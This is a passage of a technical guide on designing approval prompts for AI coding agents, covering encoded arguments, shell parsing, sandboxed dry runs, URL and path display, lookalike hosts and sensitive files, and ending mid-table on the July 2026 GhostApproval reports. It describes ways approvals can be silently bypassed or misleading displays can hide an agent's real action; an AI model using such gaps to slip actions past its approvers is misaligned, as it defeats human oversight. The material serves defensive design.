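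The client should isolate each value as a whole, not letter by letter, because forcing Arabic letters into left-to-right order makes the text illegible or changes its meaning. If a value has its own structure, such as JSON inside a string, the client should also isolate the parts within it.

When the client escapes a direction mark by printing it as a code, the mark stops working, and the words around it may appear in a different order from the one the recipient will see. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of an Arabic sentence that says YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. When its direction marks are escaped, Google appears to be the subsidiary. The Consortium suggests that editors offer a second view with the escapes turned back into characters. A prompt for an Arabic email could also offer two views, one for inspecting the marks and one showing the text as the recipient will see it.

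Escaping does not help users spot lookalike characters, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Both are visible and legitimate, so the most a client can do is warn when a word or host name mixes alphabets.

### When an argument is a secret

Showing an argument in full is risky if it contains an access token, a string that works like a password for software. The prompt may appear on a shared screen or in a company's review queue, where anyone who sees it could use the token. But the approver still needs to know that the call will send a token off the machine.

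Ideally, the call does not contain the token. The agent supplies a name such as `office-files-login`, and the client or server inserts the actual token when the call runs. The prompt can then show every argument, and the model never handles the token. However, some tools take keys as ordinary arguments, and a token can also appear in a file's contents or in the middle of a command.

The client can mask such a value with a marker like "secret: access token, 40 characters, ending 7f3a; the real value will be sent". Without the last part, an approver could easily think that the mask itself will be sent. Dummy text in the message bodies caused a similar problem when Kodathala and colleagues tested language models as approvers. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests on the full card.

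Masks can also break the rule that different calls look different, since every token appears as the same row of dots. Showing the last few characters is usually enough to tell long random tokens apart. For a short password, those characters reveal too much. An ordinary digest does too, because anyone who sees it could compute the digests of likely passwords until one matched. A digest computed with a key that only the client holds avoids this.

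The client should use its own rules to choose which values to mask. If the agent could label any value as secret, it could hide that value from the approver. A person at their own computer should be able to reveal the masked text, and the destination should always be visible.

*ArguShield* (2026) describes a layer between the agent and its tools that labels each value "keep", "ask" or "hide". The layer releases a value only if it comes from an appropriate source, the task calls for it, and it is suitable for the receiving tool. "Hide" removes a value, such as a secret token, from the outgoing call. If the client draws the prompt after the removal, the prompt can still match the call exactly without showing the secret. However, a tool that needs the token will fail.

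### Testing that different calls look different

A developer can check much of this automatically with a property test, which generates many inputs and checks that a stated rule holds for all of them. Kodathala and colleagues use one to check that calls with different digests produce different cards.

Two calls generated at random will almost always differ obviously, so a test on random pairs proves little. A better test takes one call and changes a single detail, for example by turning `true` into `"true"`, replacing a null with an empty string, adding a trailing space or an invisible character, or altering one letter in the middle of a long value.

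Cosmos sets a stronger requirement that is also easier to test. Its display must be invertible, which means a function *P* must be able to recover the original transaction from the display, except for long byte strings that a digest may replace. For an approval prompt, the rule would be *P*(*D*(*c*)) = *c*. Two different calls could then never share a display, because *P* would return the same call for both. If a developer tests 10,000 different calls and *P* recovers each one from its display, that rules out a shared display among all 49,995,000 pairs. Cosmos developers who write their own displays for particular kinds of transaction must supply both functions. The software doesn't check at run time that one reverses the other, so Cosmos strongly recommends a comprehensive set of tests.

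The test should ignore any digest or request number in the prompt, since these would make otherwise identical displays differ. Kodathala and colleagues' card, for example, includes a digest. The developer should also run the test on the collapsed view. It will fail there for long values, and the developer should consider requiring users to expand those arguments.

A display that passes the test can still mislead, because different characters can look the same to the approver. For example, some Latin and Cyrillic letters look identical on screen, but the test counts them as different. A font that lacks certain characters may also draw them all as the same empty box. A stricter test would first replace each set of lookalike letters with one standard letter, or would compare screenshots of the finished prompt on the devices people use.

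## Decoding encoded values and shell commands

A prompt can show every character of an argument that the approver still can't understand, such as the note in the upload call, `cTMgdG90YWxz`, or a long shell command. The client can decode or explain such a value and show the result too. That result may be wrong or incomplete, so the prompt has to keep it separate from the original value.

### Four common encodings

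An encoding writes data in a restricted set of characters, usually so that it can pass through systems that would mishandle the rest. It isn't encryption, and anyone can reverse it without a key. Four encodings turn up often in tool calls, shown here with the text `/q3`:

| Encoding | Result | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| URL encoding | `%2Fq3` | A percent sign and two hexadecimal digits stand for one byte |
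| Hexadecimal | `2f7133` | Two digits stand for each byte |
| Base64 | `L3Ez` | Four characters stand for three bytes |
| Unicode escapes | `\u002fq3` | A backslash, a "u" and the character's number in hexadecimal |

A byte is a number from 0 to 255. In hexadecimal, the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15, so the byte `2F` is 2 × 16 + 15 = 47, the character code for a slash. The folder in the upload call, `finance%2Fq3`, therefore decodes to `finance/q3`. MDN's *percent encoding*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, lists the codes for other punctuation, including `%25` for the percent sign.

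Base64 takes longer by hand. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, numbers the capital letters from 0 to 25, the small letters from 26 to 51 and the digits from 52 to 61, with `+` and `/` as 62 and 63. Each number takes up six bits, or binary digits. The first four characters of the note are:

| Character | c | T | M | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 28 | 19 | 12 | 32 |
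| Bits | 011100 | 010011 | 001100 | 100000 |

The same 24 bits, split into bytes, are `01110001 00110011 00100000`. These are the numbers 113, 51 and 32, which stand for "q", "3" and a space. The next two groups, `dG90` and `YWxz`, decode to "tot" and "als", so the note reads "q3 totals".

Unicode escapes need different handling because they are part of JSON's own syntax. If the agent's JSON contains `finance\u002fq3`, the client's parser turns it into `finance/q3` while reading the call, and the prompt can print that as the plain value. An escape that remains after parsing is six ordinary characters in the value, which the receiving program may or may not decode.

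### Showing the original and the decoded text

The client should show the original value with the decoded text beside it, and send only the original:

```
arg.url     text   "https://files.example.net/in?folder=finance%2Fq3"
                   folder, URL-decoded:          "finance/q3"
arg.note    text   "cTMgdG90YWxz"
                   if this is base64, it reads:  "q3 totals"
```

The second label is worded more cautiously because nothing in the call identifies the note as base64. A tool's schema can declare that an argument is in base64, but the server supplies the schema, and the declaration may be wrong.

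Sending the decoded text would change the call. A server that expects base64 would receive "q3 totals", and a decoder that follows Josefsson's rules would have to reject it because it contains a space.

Showing only the decoded text would hide differences between calls. In base64, `Zg==` decodes to the letter "f". Its second character carries the last two bits of the letter and four spare bits, which encoders must set to zero. Decoders may reject nonzero spare bits but don't have to, so `Zh==` can also decode to "f".

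Decoded text also needs to be treated like other values, such as by escaping invisible characters and masking secrets. Base64 makes a password unrecognizable at a glance but doesn't protect it. Josefsson mentions users who accidentally revealed a password when they shared a record of network traffic. If the decoded text contains an access token, the client should therefore mask the encoded original too.

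A client has to split a web address into its parts before decoding them. Berners-Lee's *URI Generic Syntax* (2005), the standard for these addresses, defines a grammar for splitting them. For example, an address ending in `folder=q3%26public%3Dtrue`, where `%26` stands for `&` and `%3D` for `=`, has one parameter, a folder named `q3&public=true`. If the client decoded the address first, it would appear to show two parameters, one of which makes the file public.

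Some addresses have no single correct reading. MDN gives both `%20` and `+` as codes for a space, depending on the context, so the `+` in `q3+totals` may or may not be a space. An address can also contain bytes that don't form valid text. The client should then leave that part encoded, because partly decoded text is harder to read than either the fully encoded or the fully decoded version.

### When ordinary words look encoded

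Many ordinary words are valid base64. The word "test" decodes to the bytes `B5 EB 2D`, and the path `src/main` is also valid because the base64 alphabet includes the slash. A client that decoded every valid string would fill the prompt with nonsense, so it needs to check that the output is readable before showing it.

An obvious way to check whether a string is Base64-encoded text is to decode it and see whether the bytes are valid UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text. The word "test" fails because its first decoded byte is `B5`, which can't begin a UTF-8 character. Every lower-case word that begins with a letter from g to v fails for the same reason. But "file" passes, even though it decodes to the printable but meaningless `~)^`.

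Requiring a minimum length prevents most of these accidents. Three random bytes are all printable ASCII about 1 time in 20, and nine random bytes about 1 time in 7,500. Nine bytes take 12 characters of base64, the length of the upload's note. Words and file names aren't random, so some false readings would remain. Numbers can be misread too, since an order number like 41424344 is also valid hexadecimal for "ABCD".

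An incorrect decoding does limited damage if the prompt always shows the original value and starts the decoded line's label with "if". For values that fail the test, the prompt could offer a "decode" button instead of a decoded line.

The test also rejects real base64 that doesn't hold text, such as an image or a compressed file. For a long value, the client should still report something like "valid base64, 27,000 bytes, not text", so the approver at least knows that the call sends a sizeable file.

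Decoders also differ in what they accept. Josefsson requires them to reject any character outside the alphabet unless the format in use permits it, but decoders that follow the standard for email attachments ignore such characters. A strict decoder therefore rejects `cTMg dG90 YWxz`, while a lenient one returns "q3 totals". Since the client can seldom determine which program will read the value, it should try decoding it leniently and note that a strict decoder would reject it. It should also recognize the variant of base64 for web addresses and file names, which replaces `+` and `/` with `-` and `_`.

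### Values encoded more than once

A value can pass through an encoder twice. In `finance%252Fq3`, the code `%25` stands for a percent sign, so the first decoding gives `finance%2Fq3` and the second gives `finance/q3`.

The call doesn't show how often the server will decode it. The address standard forbids decoding the same string more than once, in a passage that a developer posting as Karl quoted in a discussion of how to handle user names in addresses. Practice is less tidy. According to *are there lots of URLs that have non-UTF-8 percent-encoded octets in them?* (2008), a post on a mailing list of the web's standards body, double encodings exist, some of them must not be decoded twice, and only the server knows which. The prompt should therefore show each layer:

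```
folder             "finance%252Fq3"
decoded once       "finance%2Fq3"
decoded twice      "finance/q3"     (only if the server decodes twice)
```

The client needs to limit the number of layers it decodes, if only because trying four decoders in every order to a depth of five could mean 1,024 sequences. It also needs to limit the size of the output. Text in any of the four encodings doesn't get longer when decoded, but if the client unpacks compressed data as well, a few kilobytes can expand to gigabytes. Three layers and 100,000 characters would probably be enough for a prompt. When the client reaches a limit, it should print something like "still encoded after 3 layers", because the approver might otherwise take the last layer for plain text.

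### Splitting a shell command into its parts

A shell is a program that reads commands as text and runs them. One line can start several programs and connect them. Here is a harmless example, which picks two regions out of the quarterly figures:

```
cd reports && grep -E 'north|south' q3.csv | sort > regions.csv
```

The client can use a parser to display its structure under the original line:

```
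1  cd     "reports"
     if that succeeds:
2  grep   "-E"  "north|south"  "q3.csv"
     its output goes to:
3  sort   (no arguments)
     its output replaces the contents of:  "regions.csv"
```

The vertical bar outside the quotation marks is a pipe, which passes one program's output to the next. The bar inside them is ordinary text to the shell, which `grep` interprets as "or". A parser that ignored the quotation marks would treat that bar as a pipe too and report a program called `south'`.

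Mistakes like this occur in practice. *Shall We Approve?* found that the automatic scoring of SABER, a benchmark for coding agents, split commands at every vertical bar, so it counted a search for the words "ssh" or "scp" as running the file-copying program `scp`. It also counted writing a script to disk as running it, and listing scheduled jobs as installing one. Correcting these and other false alarms lowered the measured rate of harm by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points across the nine setups compared. An approval prompt with the same parser would show people the same false warnings.

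#### Normalizing the command

The client can also normalize a command, which means writing equivalent commands in one standard way. A shell parses both `grep "north"   q3.csv` and `grep north q3.csv` into the same program and two arguments. When the client prints the parsed arguments, the extra spaces and unnecessary quotation marks disappear.

The client should normalize commands using only the shell's own rules. For `rm`, the option `-rf` means the same as `-r -f`, but for `find`, `-name` is a single option. Rewriting options therefore requires knowledge of each program, and a mistake would show the approver a different command from the one about to run. The normalized version is only a reading aid, and the client still runs the original text.

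#### Strict and permissive readings

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for programs that run agents, recommends a strict parser for deciding whether a command may run without a prompt and a permissive one for spotting danger. The strict parser recognizes a small set of simple forms and treats everything else as unknown. The permissive parser looks for anything that might be dangerous, so it raises false alarms.

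An approval prompt should likewise take the breakdown above from the strict parser and its warnings from the permissive one. If the strict parser fails, the prompt should show the original command with a note that the app couldn't break it down, since a partial breakdown could leave out a program.

Joshi's strict rule requires the parser to model every character exactly as every supported shell would, and Joshi's own program didn't meet that standard when tested.

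### What the text of a command doesn't settle

Even a perfect parser has only the text to work with. Much of a command's effect depends on the machine:

| In the command | What the text shows | What decides the effect |
|---|---|---|
| `sort` | A name | Aliases, and which program the machine finds under that name |
| `"$OUT"/q3.csv` | A variable's name | The variable's value when the command runs |
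| `*.csv` | A pattern | The files in the folder at that moment |
| `$(date +%F)` | A command that runs first | Its output, which becomes part of the outer command |
| `make clean` | The name of a task | The project's Makefile, which defines the task |
| `curl https://files.example.net/list` | An address | Whatever the server returns |

The client can look up what some variables and wildcards stand for. It could print "`$OUT` is currently `/home/ana/out`" or list the 14 files that match `*.csv`. This is useful because people tend to assume that a variable has a sensible value. If `BUILD` is empty, `rm -r "$BUILD"/*` tries to delete everything on the disk. The label must include the word "currently" because the value may change before the command runs.

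Even commands that only read can depend on local settings. A version-control program such as Git can show a project's status without changing the project, but the project's configuration can make Git run other programs. Joshi therefore requires four conditions, on matters such as the folder and its configuration, before treating such a command as read-only.

### Argument lists and inline code

Some tools accept a command as a list instead of a string. The list for the search above would be `["grep", "-E", "north|south", "q3.csv"]`. The first item is the program and the others are its arguments, which the operating system passes to the program unchanged. If no shell is involved, a bar, a dollar sign or an asterisk does not have its special shell meaning.

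A command stored as a list of arguments is easier to display faithfully than one stored as a string, because the client doesn't have to parse it and can print each argument on its own line. For example, if an agent wants to delete a file called `old report.csv`, the list `["rm", "old report.csv"]` deletes the file it presumably meant. The string `rm old report.csv` instead deletes two files, `old` and `report.csv`, because it lacks quotation marks around the filename, which an approver can easily overlook. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway stores shell commands as argument lists for its approval cards.

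The drawback is that a plain list can't express a pipe or write output to a file. The agent has to make several calls, or name a shell as the program:

```
["bash", "-c", "cd reports && grep -E 'north|south' q3.csv | sort > regions.csv"]
```

This is a list of three items, but the third is a whole program. Kodathala and colleagues' card flags any interpreter that receives inline code, as with `bash -c` or `python -c`. Most inline code is harmless, but the flag is still worthwhile because the approver would otherwise read the code as data. The client can parse inline shell code and display it like any other command. For Python, it can at least restore the line breaks.

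The program that matters can also come after a wrapper command. In `timeout 60 python build.py`, `timeout` starts `python` and stops it if it is still running after a minute. Joshi lists wrappers among the things that run more than they show, along with inline code and command names stored in variables. A client can keep a list of common wrappers and display the inner command as the main one, although no such list will be complete.

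### Marking what the analyzer can't explain

Since no analyzer can explain every command, the prompt needs a policy for the ones it can't. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes one as part of a property called consent integrity. For an action *A*, a mediator outside the agent's control computes a display *R*(*A*). In its ideal form, the property has four conditions:

1. *R*(*A*) is a trusted rendering of *A*.
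2. It includes every fact about *A* that matters for security, even if an encoding obscures it.
3. The agent can't draw on, cover or answer the channel that carries the display and the approval.
4. No other action runs under the approval.

The relevant facts are which network destinations the command contacts and whether it runs code fetched from the network, reads credentials, deletes anything irreversibly, gains extra privileges, or writes outside the project's folder.

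Weng concedes that the second condition is unattainable and replaces it with one that depends on an analyzer *D*. The display must include every fact that *D* can soundly extract. If *D* can't classify an action, the display must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. This is meant to prevent a "silent approval bypass", in which an action that matters for security runs although the display showed neither the relevant fact nor a warning.

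Weng's prototype also analyzes scripts. For `python3 tidy.py`, it opens the file and checks the code inside. If the script only does a limited set of known things, the command counts as harmless and runs without a prompt. If the script assembles new code while running, the prototype marks the command as uninspectable. It also tracks where files came from, so a script that the agent downloaded earlier counts as code from the network. The check has limits even for a readable, harmless script, because the script can call other files. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) covers approvals where one of those other files changes but the approved file does not.

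#### What the guarantee covers

Weng tested the prototype on commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs, and tldr-pages, a public collection of examples of normal use. Neither was written for testing the prototype.

| | GTFOBins | tldr-pages |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 1,330 | 28,798 |
| Prompt with a specific danger | 30.5% | about 9% |
| Prompt marked "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
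| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The mark was more common on normal commands than on misuse, so it gives an approver no reason to be suspicious. A specific danger was more than three times as common on misuse, so it is the more useful signal. The comparison is rough, since GTFOBins has 478 programs and the tldr-pages have 6,503, many of them rare. Most of the marks on normal commands, covering 83.4% of the collection, appeared only because the program wasn't on the prototype's list of trusted tools. An agent that mostly uses a few dozen common programs would presumably trigger far fewer marks.

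All 133 misuses that passed without a prompt went through programs on the trusted list. Some were arguably harmless, such as creating a folder, and 85 wrote to temporary folders that the prototype didn't count as outside the project. Another 21 exposed real gaps, such as trusting ordinary tools that can start other programs. Shortening the list would catch more of these but would push the share of uninspectable normal commands toward 100%. Weng presents this trade-off as the main finding.

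The guarantee therefore covers commands that the analyzer identifies as unclassifiable, but not those it misclassifies as safe. It also sets no minimum for how much the analyzer must explain. A program that marked every command as uninspectable would satisfy the guarantee without giving the approver any useful information.

The prototype also assumes, but doesn't ensure, that every action passes through the mediator and that the agent can't tamper with the display. In tests without human participants, no harmful command in Weng's own small test set passed silently. Weng warns against relying on this result because an earlier version had the same perfect score while missing common misuses.

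A client could use such an analyzer only to label shell commands and still prompt for every one. In the cases Weng counts as silent passes, the approver would then see the command, though without a warning. For a command the analyzer can't inspect, the label "This app can't tell what `./tool` does" is more helpful than "uninspectable", and it doesn't imply that a harmless program is dangerous.

### Running the command in isolation first

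The client can also run the command where it can do no damage and report what happened. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, which removes old build files and builds a project again. The same command can delete only the `build` folder in one project and the source code and project history in another, because each project's Makefile defines its own `clean` task.

The paper's system, Caper, handles each shell command in five steps:

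1. It takes a snapshot of the container, a closed environment that holds the agent's working files.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and records the program's requests to the operating system.
3. It holds back the output and condenses the record into a short report.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's task and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changed files and passes the output to the agent. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

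An allowed command runs only once, so the approver judges the run that counts and not a rehearsal.

The report lists file changes, attempted network connections, output, and credential reads. It shows the changed lines for small text files and how much of the record it omits. On SABER, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, or roughly 150 words, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record.

The paper tests Caper on 682 SABER tasks and on YoloFS-Ext, its own set of 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also damages another file. Each of the 102 is paired with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

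| | Harm, SABER | Harm, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approver without the report | – | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | – | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The report mainly reduced false alarms. Without it, the same approver model blocked most of the harmless commands along with the harmful ones. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell at least as much, but the approver still refused 61.8% of the harmless commands. The test had only 102 tasks, so the small differences in harm may be due to chance.

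Leaving the changed lines out of the report raised harm on YoloFS-Ext from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came entirely from overwritten files, for which the report then showed only a change in size. Giving a weaker model the full report reduced the share of harmless commands it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, evidently because the model misjudged what the report showed.

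Caper added about half a second to each allowed command and a second and a half to each blocked one. On SABER, it blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. The agent completed 48.6% of tasks without harm with Caper, compared with 57.4% when nothing needed approval.

The approvers in these tests were all models, so the results don't show whether people would decide better with such a report. There is a little evidence that seeing consequences helps people. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers understood a display organized around an action's consequence better than a log of the same evidence, and they decided faster with it. The sample was too small to determine whether they also approved fewer unsafe actions.

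The method has limits that a better approver wouldn't remove. With the network off, a command that downloads something fails during its only run, so approving it afterwards doesn't help. The client can allow access to selected sites, such as package repositories, but it can't undo a sent message or a change to someone else's server. A program may also behave differently on another day or when it detects a test environment. Caper therefore instructs its approver not to treat the absence of a network or credential event as proof of safety. A prompt for a person should make these limits equally clear with a heading such as "What happened in one run without network access", and show the original command above it.

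Caper covers only shell commands. It would help little with a call like `upload_file`, whose main effect is on another machine, so the approver still has to judge that call by its arguments.

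## Marking network destinations and file paths

In the upload call, `url` decides which machine receives the data and `path` decides which file leaves. Both appear in the full list of arguments, but in a longer call they may be in ninth and twelfth place. The client should therefore copy every value that decides where an action lands to the top of the prompt, whatever the argument's name. If the project folder is `/home/ana/acme`, the upload prompt might begin like this, with the full arguments underneath:

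```
Tool: upload_file      Server: office-files (runs on this computer)

Sends to   example.net        full host: files.example.net
                              you haven't sent anything here before
           folder             "finance/q3"
Reads      /home/ana/acme/reports/q3.csv
                              inside the project folder
```

### Finding every destination

Destinations include hosts, email recipients, payment accounts, repositories, chat channels and file paths. A tool's author may name the argument `url`, `callback`, `remote` or `share_with`, so the client should look at the values. It can test whether each one, including those inside lists and nested objects, parses as a URL, an email address or a path.

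Some destinations can't be identified by their format. An account number looks like any other string of digits, and `acme/site` could be a repository or a relative path. For common tools, the client can keep its own table of which arguments are destinations. For an unfamiliar tool, it can list the destinations it recognizes and note that there may be others.

A destination can also be missing from the call. The command `git push` with no arguments sends code to the repository set in the project's configuration, so the client has to look it up. If a remote server carries out the call, the client should list that server's host too. A redirect can send a request to a different address from the one in the call, and Anthropic lists redirects among the reasons a rule about a command's text can't reliably limit where `curl` connects. The client should either stop at a redirect to a new host and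 ask again, or add "may redirect elsewhere" to the row.

For email, the prompt should print the address as well as the name, because a sender can attach the name "Ana Ruiz" to any address. Copies and blind copies need their own rows. Kodathala and colleagues put every recipient in the title of their approval card and add a line that counts them. In their worked example, a user asks for a report to go to the boss, and the email also carries a blind copy to someone else. All 15 language models they tested approved the email when given the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, and refused it when shown the card. The card also labeled the agent's text as untrusted, so the recipient list may not fully explain the refusals. The test involved no people.

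A developer can check the listing by putting a distinctive host, email address and path into each argument of a test tool in turn. Each value should appear at the top. Renaming the argument to something meaningless, such as `x7`, shouldn't change the result.

### The parts of a URL

Browser developers have worked on a similar problem for years. Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display* recommend showing only the origin (scheme, host and port) when someone has to decide whether to trust a site. The site's owner controls most of the rest of the URL and can word it to mislead. Stark (2019) proposed adding the general parts of this advice to the URL Standard.

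An approval prompt needs to show a URL's path as well as its origin. A browser user mainly needs to know whose site it is, but an approver also needs to know what the call will do there, such as whether a file will go into a finance folder or a public one. On a code-hosting site, the path may be the only part of the URL that identifies a repository's owner.

Here is how a client could treat each part of a longer version of the upload address, `https://ana:pw@files.example.net:8443/in?folder=finance%2Fq3`:

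| Part | In this URL | What it decides | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | How the data travels | Warn if it is unencrypted `http` |
| User information | `ana:pw` | The login sent to the host | "Signs in as ana", password masked |
| Host | `files.example.net` | Which machine receives the data | Top line |
| Port | `8443` | Which service on that machine | Show unless it is the scheme's default |
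| Path | `/in` | The place within the site | Its own row |
| Query | `folder=finance%2Fq3` | Further instructions or data | One row per parameter, with the decoded text |

An approval prompt should show a URL's user information on a separate row. Chromium advises browsers to omit this information wherever someone is making a security decision, but omitting it from an approval prompt would hide something the call sends. Printing it in its usual place, directly before the host, could lead a hurried reader to mistake it for the host.

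The warning about `http` matters because someone on the network between the two machines could read or change the data. Chromium's *Security UX* strongly recommends marking `http` addresses clearly. Less common schemes need different treatment. A `data:` URL contains its own content, so loading it may not involve contacting a host. A `file:` URL refers to a file and belongs with the paths.

The client should parse the URL with a well-tested library, ideally the one that will make the request. If a different library finds the end of the host in a different place, the prompt will show the wrong host. Chromium recommends displaying URLs in canonical form and warns developers not to write their own code to produce it. In its example, `https://ExAmPle.com:443/one/%2e./Tw%2fo/` becomes `https://example.com/Tw%2fo/`. The library puts the host in lower case, drops the default port, and decodes `%2e.`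 to `..`, which cancels the folder `one`. It leaves `%2f` encoded because decoding it would add a level to the path.

When space is short, the client should move the end of a URL to another row rather than cut it, because the end may contain the data that the call sends. A browser can usually cut the end, since the origin comes at the start. If the host is too long, the client should cut it from the front and keep at least the registrable domain.

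### Picking out the registrable domain

The registrable domain is the part of a host name that someone registered, and whoever registered it controls all the names under it. It consists of a public suffix and the label before it, where a label is the text between dots. A public suffix is an ending, such as `com` or `co.uk`, under which unrelated parties can register names. Volunteers maintain a Public Suffix List, and most programming languages have a library that reads it.

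The client takes the host from the parsed URL, finds the longest public suffix at the end of it, and adds the label to its left:

| Host in the call | Public suffix | What to emphasize |
|---|---|---|
| `files.example.net` | `net` | `example.net` |
| `files.example.co.uk` | `co.uk` | `example.co.uk` |
| `example.net.storage.test` | `test` | `storage.test` |
| `3221225985` | none | `192.0.2.1`, marked as a numeric address |

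A client that always emphasized the last two labels would highlight `co.uk` in the second row, a suffix that thousands of unrelated companies share. The third host begins with `example.net` but belongs to whoever registered `storage.test`. The last host is an IP address written as a single number (192 × 2²⁴ + 2 × 2⁸ + 1), a form that many programs accept. Chromium recommends converting such addresses to the usual four-part form.

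Chromium also suggests highlighting only the registrable domain when a full URL has to appear, though Chrome's own address bar doesn't do this, according to the same guidelines. Chrome did test an address bar that showed only the domain, partly to find out whether it protected people from phishing. Google later ended the experiment, Chrome Unboxed reported, so it doesn't prove that emphasis alone changes decisions. Highlighting the domain in an approval prompt has little downside, because the full host stays visible.

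The four hosts in the table make a good first test. Developers can use Trickuri, an open-source tool from Chromium, to check by hand how their prompts display many more URLs.

### Names that resemble other names

Host names can contain letters from almost any script. The network carries them in an ASCII form called Punycode, in which each label with non-ASCII letters starts with `xn--`, so `münchen.example` becomes `xn--mnchen-3ya.example`. Replacing the "a" in `example.net` with the Cyrillic "а" gives a lookalike whose Punycode form is plainly different, `xn--exmple-4nf.net`.

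Chrome has rules for when to display a domain name in its own script and when to fall back to Punycode. The Punycode form stops the name from passing for another, though users aren't expected to decode it. A prompt can follow Chrome's rules on the main line and put the other form underneath. Chromium suggests that any note about non-ASCII characters should be information and not a warning. This seems right, because a client that warned about every such name would flag a Greek or Thai user's own addresses as suspicious.

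Resemblance to a name the user already deals with is a better reason for a warning. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of easily confused characters, which a client can use to replace each character in a name with a standard lookalike. The client should warn if a host's name differs from a known host's name but the two become identical after this replacement. This also catches names written entirely in one foreign alphabet, which a test for mixed alphabets misses. The warning can be specific: "This looks like example.net, which you have used before, but it is a different name." The same comparison works for email addresses.

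Chromium recommends a font that distinguishes 0 from o and 1 from l. It also recommends escaping symbols that resemble the browser's own security signs, such as a padlock.

Comparing letters doesn't catch a name like `google-update.com`, Chromium's example of a host that misleads without looking like an imitation. Chromium's guidelines don't cover such names. An approval prompt can do slightly better if it knows which domains the user or the company owns.

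A developer can test this by entering `example.net` as a known host and then trying the Cyrillic version, which should produce the warning. `münchen.example` should produce only the note.

### From the written path to the actual file

The path in a call may differ from the resolved path, which is the file's actual location. The cause is often innocent. For example, if `reports` in Ana's project is a symbolic link to her team's shared folder, `/srv/shared/reports`, then `reports/q3.csv` looks like a project file, but editing it changes the file for the whole team.

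The client can find the resolved path as follows:

1. Determine which folder the path is relative to. This is the working folder of the program that will open the file, which may not be the client's. In `cd reports && sort q3.csv > regions.csv`, it is `reports`.
2. Make the path absolute, expanding shorthand such as `~` for the home folder.
3. Follow every symbolic link from left to right, including links in the middle of the path, with the operating system's own function.
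4. If the file doesn't exist yet, resolve the folder that will contain it and add the new name. If the name is already a link to a missing file, resolve the link's target.
5. Resolve the project folder in the same way and compare the two, folder by folder.
6. Show the resolved path, and the original if it differs.

The client has to complete step 3 before it simplifies any `..`, which means "the folder above". If it shortened `reports/../q3.csv` by editing only the text, it would get `/home/ana/acme/q3.csv`, but the operating system follows the `reports` link first and reaches `/srv/shared/q3.csv`.

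In step 5, a simple text comparison would place `/home/ana/acme-old/q3.csv` inside `/home/ana/acme`, because the first path begins with the second. The comparison has to match whole folder names instead, and ignore case where the file system does.

If the client can't resolve a local path, it should stop the write. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that Cursor versions before 3.0 could write without approval in that situation. The client can't resolve paths on a remote server, so the prompt should print those as written and note that only the server can resolve them.

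Some Windows file paths are also network destinations. In `\\server\share\file`, `server` is a host. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for approval before a command uses such a path because opening it can send the user's Windows credentials to that host. The prompt should show the file and also list the host under "Sends to".

#### Resolving again before the write

The location a path resolves to can change while the prompt is open. A background command, another agent or a file-syncing program may replace a folder with a link, and an approver may take an hour to respond. The client should therefore resolve the path again immediately before every write that needed a prompt. If the result differs from the path the approver saw, the client should refuse the write or ask again.

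The path could still change to point to a different file in the brief time between that check and the write. A client can prevent this by opening the file first, confirming which file the system has opened, and writing through that open file. An approved read, such as the one in the upload call, needs the same protection because the wrong file could otherwise leave the machine.

Resolving a path can't reveal a hard link, which is a second name for the same file. Both names have equal standing, so there is no link to follow.

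A developer can use a temporary folder to test how the prompt handles file paths. The prompt should show a linked folder's real location and treat a neighboring folder with a similar name as outside the project. If a link changes while the prompt is open, the write should not go ahead.

### Locations that deserve a flag

Writing outside the project is worth a flag on its own, but some files matter more than others. The following groups draw on NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the company's own security testers:

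| Location | Examples | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | `~/.ssh`, `.env` files | They give access to other systems |
| Shell startup files | `~/.zshrc` | The shell runs them automatically |
| Settings of other tools | `~/.gitconfig`, `~/.curlrc` | They can redirect data to another address |
| Program folders | `~/.local/bin` | A file there can run in place of a familiar program |
| Agent settings | `CLAUDE.md`, `.cursorrules`, hooks | They shape or extend what the agent does later |

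Agent settings files are often inside the project folder, so a check that flags only paths outside the folder will miss them. Some of these are rules files, which OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* classifies as "persistent steering" because the agent reads them again in later sessions.

The client should apply the list to the resolved path, and the flag should give the reason. "Your shell runs this file every time it starts" is more useful than "sensitive file". The flag should also distinguish reading from writing. Reading `~/.zshrc` is mostly harmless, but reading is the main danger with a login key.

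NVIDIA recommends that companies block writes to known sensitive paths, not just flag them, even if the user approves, and that only the user, editing by hand, be able to change an agent's configuration. This is sensible for hooks, which run commands. It seems too strict for a plain instruction file, because people do ask agents to add a line to `CLAUDE.md`, and a clear prompt lets them see the line first. Claude Code asks in such cases. According to VibeCodeHQ's summary of its releases, the June version added prompts before writes to several shell startup files and to Git's settings folder.

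A developer can check the list by proposing a write to one file from each group, once by its usual path and once through a symbolic link. Both proposals should produce the same flag.

### The reports of July 2026

In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported that approval prompts in six coding assistants could name a different file from the one the assistant would write. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* gives the vendors' responses:

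| Product | Vendor's position | Status |
|---|---|---|
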